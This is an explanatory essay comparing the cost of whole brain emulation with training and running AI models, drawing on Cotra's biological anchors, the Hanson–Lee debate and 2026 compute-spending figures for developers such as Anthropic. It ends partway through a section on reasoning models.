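# Emulating a brain versus training an AI: how skipping learning changes the cost comparison

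## What does it mean to say that an emulation skips learning?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology in which engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model so that it behaves as that brain would. Nobody has done this for a human being. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), work is furthest along in worms and fruit flies, where models capture particular behaviours or circuits. In machine learning, the established way of making capable software, developers start with a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and change them little by little until the network does its task well. Either route could in principle produce software that does a skilled person's intellectual work.

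An emulation would skip learning by copying a brain that already has the skills. Developers of a trained network have to compute its competence into its weights, and they pay for every step. Engineers copying a brain would not have to repeat the evolution that shaped it or the decades its owner spent learning. This may not save money, because scanning a brain may cost more than training a network, and the copy may cost more to run.

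### Counting computation

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication. Amounts of computation are measured in FLOP, and rates of computation in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^18 FLOP in a thousand seconds. Researchers usually quote the computation for training an AI as a total and the computation for running a brain model as a rate, so comparing them requires specifying how long the brain model will run.

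*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines training in its glossary as a multi-stage process in which a model learns from data through repeated adjustments to its weights. Inference is running the trained model to produce output, which in most current systems leaves the weights unchanged. Training is therefore a fixed cost that the developer pays once, however long the model works, while inference is a running cost that grows with every hour each copy works.

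### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that makes one machine behave like another. In the script of an explanatory video, Liu and Writer give the example of a handheld game console, whose games anyone can play on an ordinary computer with the right emulator.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that gave the field much of its vocabulary, distinguish this from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outward results. An emulation also matches the internal causal dynamics that produce them, at some suitable level of description. They give a version in symbols too. Suppose a system has a state x(t), which changes by a rule f under inputs I, and an output O(t), which a function g reads off the state:

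x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X, rule F and readout G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, after a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

It is too much to ask that a brain model do exactly what the original brain would have done. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial error grows until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer test, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy would then do something the original might well have done. This test seems sufficient for a cost comparison, since an employer wants a competent accountant and has little use for predicting exactly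 what one particular accountant would have done.

Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can write in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, however, it will most likely make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. On their definition, the diary model is a simulation. It is also a product of machine learning, so imitating a person from records still means paying for training, however convincing the result.

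### Turing's adult and child

The choice between the two routes is older than either technology. Turing (1950) considered how one might get a computer to pass for a human being in typed conversation, and guessed that the program would need no more than about 10^9 binary digits of storage. Turing wrote roughly a thousand digits of program a day. At that pace, sixty programmers working for fifty years could produce an adult mind by hand, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". (The sum comes out at 1.1 × 10^9 digits, with no weekends off.)

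Turing wanted a quicker method than programming an adult mind directly. He described an adult mind as the product of its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He therefore proposed programming a child's mind, which might be fairly simple, and then educating it. As a first approximation, he assumed that the education would take about as much work as a human child's.

That left the problem of finding a good child machine. Turing expected to build one, try teaching it, and then try another. He compared this procedure to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to that structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. It ought to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that fixes it.

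Machine learning broadly followed the plan to build a child's mind and teach it. Emulation returns to the plan to build an adult mind, but sixty programmers would not have to write the program, because billions of working examples already exist.

### Porting a program without a manual

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) likened copying a brain to porting software, which means moving it to a new language or machine. He argued that one can port a program without understanding it, provided one understands the language it was written in. He gave a fuller version in an interview with Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. A firm wants to move an old program to a new computer. A programmer can watch the old program, guess how it works, and write a new one that does the same thing. Or the programmer can write an emulator that makes the new computer behave like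 the old one, and run the old program unchanged. Machine learning resembles the first option, except that an automatic procedure does most of the guessing.

The analogy is right that copyists don't need to understand everything they copy. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that an emulation needs only a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its parts change from moment to moment. It doesn't need an explanation of why a patch of cortex is organised the way it is. If the hypothesis holds, engineers could copy a chess master without any theory of how the master picks moves.

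Comparing brain emulation to emulating a computer's language is a strained analogy, because a brain, unlike a computer, has no specification. Lee's *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* (2011) made this its main argument against Hanson. A computer's designers wrote down which details matter, so an emulator's author can safely ignore the rest, including the physics of the transistors. Nobody wrote such a list for neurons, so anyone modelling them must guess what to leave out, and Lee expected the small errors to grow as they do in long-range weather forecasts. Lee also objected to the word "porting", which usually means modifying software that one understands.

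The weather comparison is weaker than it looks because, as a reader remarked under Lee's post, a weather model that cannot forecast a given day weeks ahead can still simulate a realistic climate. Doing so is analogous to passing the soft test.

Hanson replied in *Signal Mappers Decouple* that evolution built brains to process signals, and that any signal processor must shield its signals from the rest of its physics to work. People go on functioning after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of drugs, which suggests that much of the brain's chemistry can vary without ruining the computation. If so, a usable model needs only the signals that matter and the way each type of cell turns inputs into outputs. Hanson conceded that nobody knows how many signals matter.

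Lee replied in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* that finding the relevant signals already requires understanding the brain in some detail. Hanson had pointed to artificial ears, which 200,000 people were using, but Lee noted that their makers never scanned an ear. They knew what an ear does and built a device that does it another way. This objection seems fair. Lee's other example, that computers could not predict how proteins fold despite all that biologists knew of the chemistry, is now out of date. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of a great many proteins. But AlphaFold is a trained network that learned from known structures, so its success gives little support to the hope of skipping training.

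The remaining disagreement between Hanson and Lee is narrower than either made it sound. Hanson's position requires a decent model of how each cell type processes signals, so someone still has to understand the brain at least at the level of cells. Lee doubted that anyone could build such a model, or that it would ever be small enough to run. A cost comparison should count the work of developing these models as part of the cost of emulation, but nobody has a firm figure for it.

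### What the copied brain contains

The phrase "skipping learning" runs together several things that a copied brain would hold.

One is inherited structure: the cell types, the layout of the regions and the general wiring plan. This is roughly Turing's initial state. Machine learning developers have to find a substitute for it by designing networks and training methods.

An emulation also copies learned content, meaning whatever experience has left in the connections between neurons. This includes a profession, a native language, and the many things nobody taught on purpose, such as how to tell that a client is annoyed. The saving is clearest here. Hanson observed that copies of an emulated person need no upbringing or professional training and could start work at once. Copies of a trained network can also start at once, so this is an advantage over human workers but not over machine learning.

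The saving is also limited to what the original person knew. An emulated contract lawyer would have to study surgery to become a surgeon, and somebody would have to pay for the computer in the meantime. Hanson expected such training to work like software development, with a large upfront cost that the trained copies recover by charging more than they cost to run.

To go on learning, an emulation also needs plasticity, the changes in synapses and neurons by which a brain learns and remembers. A scan of preserved tissue shows the connections that past changes produced, but not how they change, so the modellers have to supply the rules. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models partly on these abilities. Their plasticity scale runs from a completely static network to one that grows and prunes its own connections, and their learning scale runs from no learning to learning over seconds, days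 and finally years. An emulation with static connections would still have skipped the original's education, but it couldn't store a new fact in the way the original did. Trained networks with fixed weights have a similar limitation and still do a great deal of useful work, helped by written notes and long inputs, but nobody knows whether a human mind could manage that way.

Modellers tune the parameters of a brain model until it reproduces recorded neural activity. Where they have no recordings, they must infer the parameters from the brain's structure, and Zanichelli and colleagues point out that this leaves many of them undetermined. Training an AI also consists of tuning parameters to match data. An emulation of a lawyer may therefore skip the learning that made the person a lawyer but still need a good deal of fitting before it works.

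### The two bills

The comparison comes down to two sums. To get h copy-hours of work, where a copy-hour is one copy of the system working for one hour, the totals are:

- machine learning: T + h·m
- emulation: S + h·e

T is the cost of training, and S is the cost of scanning and modelling. Running one copy for an hour costs m for the trained system and e for the emulation. A thousand copies working for an hour count the same as one copy working for a thousand hours. The costs have to be in money because training is mostly computation but scanning is largely laboratory work, which can't be measured in FLOP.

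Skipping training replaces the fixed cost T with S but doesn't change e, the hourly cost of running the emulation. Over h copy-hours, the average cost per copy-hour is T/h + m for the trained AI and S/h + e for the emulation, so the fixed part of each shrinks as h grows. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) similarly notes that serving more users spreads out the cost of training a model, but inference is a new expense each time. A buyer who wants very many hours of work should therefore care mostly about m and e. The break-even point is the number of copy-hours, if there is one, at which the two total costs are equal.

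These quantities are not fully independent. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* describes several ways developers can use more computation in training to use less in inference, or the reverse, at the same level of performance. In its simple model, output is proportional to I·T^c, where I is inference computation, T here is training computation, and c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At c = 1, ten times the training gives the same output with a tenth of the inference. This tradeoff holds over a few orders of magnitude at most. An estimate should therefore use values of T and m that belong together, because a system with both the smallest known T and the smallest known m may not exist. A similar tradeoff probably applies to emulation, since research into which biological details a model can leave out would add to S and lower e.

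The comparison also has to use hours of equal work, so if a trained system does in one hour what an emulation does in ten, we must divide its m by ten. S includes different kinds of expenses. Each new person needs a new scan, but models of how each type of cell behaves could be reused for every later brain, which is one reason to expect the first emulation to be the most expensive.

Neither total includes the cost of evolution or of the original person's upbringing, because the engineers don't have to pay for them. Those costs still affect the comparison through T. If machine learning had to redo the computation of one human lifetime, or of the whole evolution of nervous systems, an emulation would avoid that much computation.

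## How much computation went into evolution and a human lifetime?

The best-known estimates come from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and wanted to forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so Cotra looked for amounts of computation in biology that might serve as a guide, and called them biological anchors. Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), describes them as "intuitively compelling guesses", which seems a fair description.

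Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors are based on computation that nervous systems have already done, while her other four start from the size of the model that developers would have to train.

### A human lifetime

Cotra assumes that a human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, the central value of an estimate that is uncertain by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). She also assumes that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from an infant to peak productivity. Multiplying the two gives the computation of a lifetime:

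10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

Summaries of Cotra's report disagree about how much computation goes into a human lifetime. Steven Byrnes, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, gives 10^24, while Epoch AI writes that plugging in the brain's FLOP/s suggests about 10^27. Byrnes is right, because the report gives 10^24 as the computation that a brain does, then multiplies it by a thousand to guess what a machine-learning system would need. A further correction raised the median to about 10^28.

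Cotra had several reasons for the factor of a thousand, which she calls somewhat arbitrary. The systems of 2020 already learned from far more experience than a person gets. A human would need about a hundred lifetimes to read the text on which OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had 10,000 lifetimes of practice. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language, which developers would have to supply. Training a larger model also takes more computation, both because the model does more computation per second and because it needs more data.

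The last reason was an analogy with other technologies. Paul Christiano had briefly compared human inventions with their natural counterparts. The inventions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra thought training a model was more like manufacturing it.

The step from 10^27 to 10^28 rests on an argument about markets. AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around a million dollars. If that much computation, or somewhat more, were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it by 2020. So Cotra ruled out values below 10^23 and discounted values between there and 10^27, with smaller discounts for higher values. This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime estimate and raised the median of the rest.

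Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, mainly because of the market argument and because models consistently needed many more examples than people do to learn a comparable task. An anchor's weight is Cotra's probability that the least computation sufficient to train a transformative model with 2020 methods is roughly the amount the anchor estimates. In an interview with Filan, Cotra said that the lifetime anchor "would require a real break from how machine learning works".

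### Every nervous system since the first

Cotra estimated the computation in evolution by multiplying the amount going on at a typical moment by the time since neurons appeared. Tiny worms called nematodes account for most of this computation, with between 10^20 and 10^22 alive at any time. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so Cotra estimated that each worm performs 10^4 FLOP/s. Animals split off from other life about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds.

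10^21 creatures × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s

10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 s = 10^41 FLOP

Today's seven billion humans perform another 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s on the same assumptions, nearly as much as the worms. But for most of the period there were few humans or none, so Cotra treated the average creature as a nematode. She calls these creatures ancestors, but her sum covers the whole population on which natural selection worked, and the great majority of that population were not ancestors. The total is 10^17 times the lifetime figure.

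Cotra gave this anchor a weight of 10%, the difference between her 90% probability that evolution's computation or less would be enough and her 80% probability that an anchor with less computation would be enough. Evolution seemed an inefficient way to find intelligence. At 10^25 FLOP/s, the world's nervous systems perform as much computation in a hundredth of a second as AlphaStar's entire training used, so if developers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Animal populations were also as large as their habitats could feed, which may be far larger than a search for intelligence requires. Cotra nevertheless left the median at 10^41 FLOP, partly to make up for computation that the sum leaves out.

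### The anchors in between

The remaining anchors describe a model that performs about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times Cotra's figure for the brain. A subjective second is the time in which the model processes as much as a person does in a second. The training computation is then

F × H × K·P^α

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, H is the horizon in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K·P^α is the number of data points the model needs. Cotra took K and α from the way data requirements had grown in existing models, with α around 0.8.

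The horizon is how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A next-word prediction can be checked immediately, but an animal has to live for years before it reproduces or fails to. Cotra regarded the horizon as her biggest source of uncertainty and split the neural-network anchor into three versions, with median horizons of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year.

All three versions have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The short-horizon median of 10^31 FLOP corresponds to roughly 3 × 10^13 data points of 32 seconds each. Making the horizon a thousand times longer multiplies the total FLOP by about a thousand, or somewhat more.

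| Anchor | What training has to redo | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person's learning, from a baby's learning algorithm that developers can write down | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Skills that a model can learn from feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Evolution's search for a good learner, in a space as compact as the genome and with faster search methods | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
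| Neural network, medium horizon | Skills that need feedback over hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Evolution's search for a good learner, across all the parameters of a brain-sized network | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Natural selection's whole search, with no gain in efficiency | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra assigns the other 10% to the possibility that even evolution's computation would be too little. Epoch AI puts the neural-network anchors near 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37 and the genome anchor near 10^33. It also swaps the weights of the short and long horizons. The table follows Cotra's text, but a factor of ten would not change the conclusions of such a rough comparison.

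The long-horizon and genome anchors both assume that evolution's important product was the ability to learn new skills quickly. To train that ability directly, developers might have to let a model spend months learning something, measure how well it did, adjust it slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. With a long horizon and a brain-sized network, this takes nearly as much computation as evolution did.

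The genome anchor requires less computation because natural selection adjusted genomes rather than individual synapses, and a human genome holds only about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes. If developers could find an equally compact description of a good learner, they would have far fewer numbers to tune. Cotra doubted that they could do so soon. Each parameter in an ordinary network takes part in roughly 1 to 100 operations per step, whereas each parameter in such a compact design would have to govern millions.

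With short horizons, developers need to repeat almost none of evolution's work. They rely either on skills learned over seconds carrying over to longer tasks, or on finding useful work that needs little long-term planning.

### Does the evolution figure hold up?

Cotra's was not the first attempt at this sum. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, counted neurons instead of worms. They gave each of the world's 10^19 insects as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, and added a factor of ten for all other animals, which makes 10^25 neurons. They calculated that a computer replaying a billion years of this in one year would need between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron has. Over the year, that adds up to between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. (The costs per neuron that they list run from about 1 to 10^10 FLOP/s, which seems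 to give a low end of 10^34 FLOP/s, not 10^31.)

Cotra's figure is near the bottom of this range. It amounts to one operation per second for each neuron that Shulman and Bostrom count. If a neuron does much more than that, the figure is too low, conceivably by ten orders of magnitude.

Shulman and Bostrom also pointed out that much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence. A lot of it acted on the contest between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. In very dangerous surroundings, animals died too young to benefit from better learning. An engineer running an artificial version of evolution could avoid all this. They thought this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, with no good way to tell which.

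Other critics, including Nuño Sempere, argued that the figure is too low because it counts only the computation done by brains and not the computation needed to simulate their environment. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), estimated how much two of Sempere's example environments would add. The video game Minecraft needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and one simulation of Earth's atmosphere ran on hardware capable of 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Running them for a billion years would take about 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP respectively, which is negligible compared with 10^41 FLOP.

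That result depends on every creature sharing one environment. If each of the 10^21 nematodes needed its own game of Minecraft, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP, and the worms' brains would account for a negligible share. The blogger Meandering Moose proposed simulating the atoms of all living things and their surroundings, and got 10^60 FLOP while allowing only one operation per atom per second. That figure seems to measure something other than the computation needed to evolve intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom thought it unlikely that the best place to evolve intelligence would be a close copy of nature, and expected a purpose-built environment to do better. An environment that takes little computation may well be enough, but nobody has shown how little would suffice.

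In *A review of the bio anchors report* (2022), Jennifer Lin also argued that the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment and the bodies that connect brains to it. Her more serious objection was that nobody knows how to specify the range of brain designs that natural selection explored. Brains have intricate feedback loops, and their structure changes during life. A project that defined the range too narrowly could use 10^41 FLOP on artificial evolution and still never have access to the right design. If that can happen, the evolution anchor isn't an upper bound. One commenter on the review thought the disagreement was entirely about priors, since Lin seemed to give this kind of failure a probability of about 50%, Cotra 10%, and the commenter at most 5%.

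Ege Erdil used the energy available to try to bound the computation that went into evolution. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, and at 3 kelvin this budget would allow about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then lowered the figure because a FLOP takes a hundred to a thousand erasures, real systems use far more than the minimum energy, evolution didn't use all the available energy, and the Earth is about a hundred times warmer than 3 kelvin. This left 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

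Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the energy a human body uses for each FLOP its brain performs. They assumed that the average joule reaching the Earth supported less computation than a joule used by the body, which gave an upper bound of about 2 × 10^40 FLOP. Using the brain's energy alone raised the bound to 6 × 10^40. Their best guesses were far lower, at 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37, so it would be a mistake to quote 2 × 10^40 as a new central estimate.

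The upper bound is also less certain than it looks. At the efficiency of a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on about 20 watts, a billion years of the Earth's energy budget would yield roughly 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Reducing that to 6 × 10^40 requires a further discount of more than six orders of magnitude, and the bound is only as reliable as that discount. Ahuja and Schmidt themselves call the conversion of energy into FLOP "very weird". Still, it is mildly reassuring that estimates based on worms, insects and energy are all consistent with a figure around 10^41 FLOP.

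### How lucky was the Earth?

All these estimates describe one planet on which evolution produced intelligence. Erdil pointed out in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* that evolution may have failed on a great many others, in which case the computation done on Earth understates the difficulty of the search. Success on Earth doesn't settle the question, because every civilisation will look back on a history in which intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. This observation selection effect is the main subject of Shulman and Bostrom's paper.

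The Self-Sampling Assumption and the Self-Indication Assumption are two ways of reasoning from one's own existence. Suppose a fair coin decides how many people come into existence, ten if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and each person wakes in a numbered room. Someone finds that their room is among the first ten. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who exist. Waking in one of those rooms is certain after heads and has a 1% chance after tails, so heads is a hundred times likelier than tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that existing at all is evidence that there are many observers. This favours tails by a hundred to one, which cancels the first effect and leaves heads and tails equally likely.

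The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be many more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom grant that some readers will object to drawing so strong a conclusion from almost no evidence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence of how hard it was, so any evidence has to come from facts that the selection effect doesn't guarantee.

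Convergent evolution gives some evidence about whether intelligence evolved by luck. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses, crows and elephants have all since evolved complex learning, memory and tool use on separate branches. Human observers were bound to find these abilities in their own ancestry, however unlikely they were to evolve, but not in octopuses. Crow-level intelligence was therefore probably not very hard to evolve, provided that a crow's kind of intelligence could develop into a human's. The step from there to human intelligence happened only once, as did the origin of nervous systems, so either could still have depended on luck.

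Timing is the other source of evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter defined hard steps as evolutionary changes that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, the gaps between them tend to be about as long as the time left over at the end. The Earth has roughly a billion years left, so there can't have been many hard steps. Hanson calculated that if there were seven, only 21% of the planets that completed them would have done so as early as the Earth did. *We Might Not Be So Strange* (Ball, 2025) discusses more recent research suggesting that the supposed hard steps may not have been so improbable.

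To turn this into FLOP, Erdil used a later model by Hanson in which about one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation that spreads through space, after about six hard steps. Multiplying evolution's computation by 10^20 would overstate the correction. Shulman and Bostrom note that the chance of completing n hard steps in time t grows as t^n. With six steps, a single planet that stayed habitable for about 2,000 times as long would have the same chance as 10^20 planets, because 2,000^6 is nearly 10^20.

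Erdil concluded that the correction is at most six orders of magnitude, which would raise 10^41 to 10^47, but it might be zero. If hard steps are evenly spaced, the last one happened around 300 million years ago. Erdil thinks all the abilities relevant to general intelligence developed in the last ten million years. An engineer who could start from the nervous systems of ten million years ago would then have no hard steps left to repeat.

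### What an emulation gets without paying

Only 10^24 and 10^41 are estimates of the computation that went into an adult human brain. The other anchors, which start at 10^28, are guesses at how much computation developers might need to get a comparable result by training.

The corrections to the evolution figure affect only T, the computation needed for training. They don't change how much computation an emulation needs, because it copies a brain that evolution and upbringing have already shaped.

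The lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP is small enough that emulations put to work could soon use as much computation as the original brain did in its upbringing. If an emulation ran at Cotra's 10^15 FLOP/s, one copy would take about 280,000 hours to use that much, and a thousand copies would together take about twelve days.

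## What does machine learning pay to train a model and then to run it?

A language model such as GPT-3 learns by predicting text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. Researchers estimate that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and that inference takes about 2.

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition. To process a token, the computer multiplies each weight by a signal and adds the result to a running total. In training it does the same, then works backwards through the network to find how a small change in each weight would have affected the prediction. This backward pass adds about 4 operations per weight, twice as many as the forward pass, because the computer has to calculate the effect of every intermediate signal as well as every weight.

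For a model with N parameters that learns from D tokens:

training = 6·N·D FLOP

inference = 2·N FLOP per token

Training therefore takes as much compute as running the model on 3D tokens, three times the number in its training text. This ratio doesn't depend on the model's size, because N cancels out. Many current models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and for these models N counts only the active parameters.

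Suppose a model has 10^11 active parameters and learns from 1.7 × 10^14 tokens. Training it takes 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or about 10^26 FLOP in total. Running it takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A copy that produces 10 tokens a second, which is about 450 words a minute and faster than people talk, performs 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a five-hundredth of Cotra's figure for the brain. The copy would have to run for about 1.6 million years, or 14 billion copy-hours, to use as much computation as training did.

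The formulas leave out attention, the step in which a model compares the current token with the earlier ones. A conventional network of this size might pass about 10,000 numbers from each layer to the next. On a rough count, attention would then need as many operations as the weights once the text reached about 60,000 tokens. Developers have found forms of attention that need fewer operations, but 2·N still undercounts the operations in a system that works through very long documents.

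### Training runs in 2026

Developers usually keep secret how much computation they use to train their models. But in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. These included some of the most capable models of their time.

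*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, also quotes the remark that "in many cases they used considerably less" and relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and an automatic procedure adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely.

The figure surprised people who had tried to estimate it from outside. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, had guessed that the models in the Claude Opus 4 series each took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Nesov now guessed that the model had about 450 billion active parameters and was trained on 60 tokens per active parameter. By the rule above, training it would take about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and running it would take about 9 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Training such a model would take as much computation as running one copy at 10 tokens a second for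 about 250,000 years. The figure for the example model is 1.6 million years because its training text is unusually long, at about 1,700 tokens per parameter.

The word "most" allows for larger models, and Nesov thought Anthropic's biggest, Mythos and Fable, could well be above 10^26 FLOP. Nesov used 3 × 10^26 as a working figure for one of them and guessed about 1.5 × 10^27 for a run Anthropic had put off until January 2027. Other developers may also need more compute than Anthropic. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, though McCandlish can't see their data. For comparison, a common outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, is 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

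We can estimate the cost of 10^26 FLOP using Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs at most about 10^15 FLOP/s. We assume that chips achieve 40% of this maximum, because they spend part of a training run waiting for data, and that an hour on one chip costs $2.

10^26 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 FLOP/s) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 70 million H100-hours

70 million H100-hours × $2 = $140 million

About 24,000 chips could do this in four months. At the same price, a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would cost $420 million, and one of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP about $2.1 billion. The $2 price is an assumed round number. Anthropic told investors that it pays significantly more for computing on short-term commitments than for comparable long-term capacity, and short-term commitments made up about half of what it bought in the third quarter of 2026.

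### What the final run leaves out

Developing a leading model costs more than a single training run. Developers test designs on small models, abandon runs that go wrong, and train versions they never release. They also pay for data and staff. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates attempts, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and then trains on them, which takes another 6. Each token used for training therefore takes at least 8 FLOP per parameter, and more if the developer discards many of the attempts.

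Company accounts give some idea of the size of these expenses. Epoch AI compared Anthropic with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from press reports of its projections in late 2025.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
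|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Computing for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing for inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | counted under staff | 86 | 48 |

Anthropic spent 1.5 times as much on developing models as on running them, MiniMax nearly 4 times as much and Z.ai 20 times as much. Anthropic had the most customers of the three and the lowest ratio, as one would expect if research is a fixed cost.

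Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Less than a third of this went to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That leaves about $6 billion for research and training in six months, enough for more than forty training runs at $140 million each.

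Anthropic released far fewer than forty models of that size in the period, so the final training runs of its released models were probably a small part of its research spending. The exact share is unclear because some of the $6 billion must have gone into models released later, some of which may have been much larger.

Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about a ninetyfold increase in the annual rate, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Yet training most of its 2026 models took less than five times the computation that outsiders estimate for GPT-4. Most of the extra money must have gone to running models, research, and the few largest training runs.

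Staff cost much less than computing. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports third-quarter costs of $1.711 billion for personnel, including $1.1 billion paid in shares, and $9.9 billion for computing. Leaving salaries out of an estimate of T therefore doesn't make it far wrong, but counting only the final training run could make it too low by a factor of ten or more.

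A developer who already knows a good training recipe might pay for little beyond the final run, but one who has to discover it also pays for the research. S includes research too, so a comparison between the first emulation and a new kind of trained model should include research on both sides. A comparison between the hundredth emulation and a routine new model can leave most of it out.

### Paying at inference instead

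The simplest way to trade training computation against inference is to change the size of the model. With 10^26 FLOP for training and 60 tokens per parameter, a developer could train a model with about 5.3 × 10^11 active parameters. Running it would take more than 10^12 FLOP per token, five times as much as the example model, which uses the same amount of training computation. The larger model would probably be more capable, but a developer that expects heavy use may still prefer to train the smaller one on more text than would otherwise make sense.

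Epoch AI's simple model, with output proportional to I·T^c, also implies how much computation to spend on inference (I) and on training (T). To get a given output for the least total computation, a developer should choose

T = c·I

With c around 1, the two amounts should be about equal. A company with very few customers should therefore spend little on training and accept a high cost per use, while one with very many should spend more on training to lower the cost per use. The spending in the table can't test this properly, because this year's research spending pays for models that customers will use next year.

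Long reasoning shifts computation the other way, from training to running. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each token of those steps takes the same 2·N FLOP as a token of the answer. If a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, it uses 41 times as much computation as it would without the reasoning. The model is no bigger, but the extra computation is repeated for every question.

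Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models gives some evidence that this can replace a larger initial training run. In pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3, a reasoning model. But on an Anthropic index that combines many tests of ability, GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

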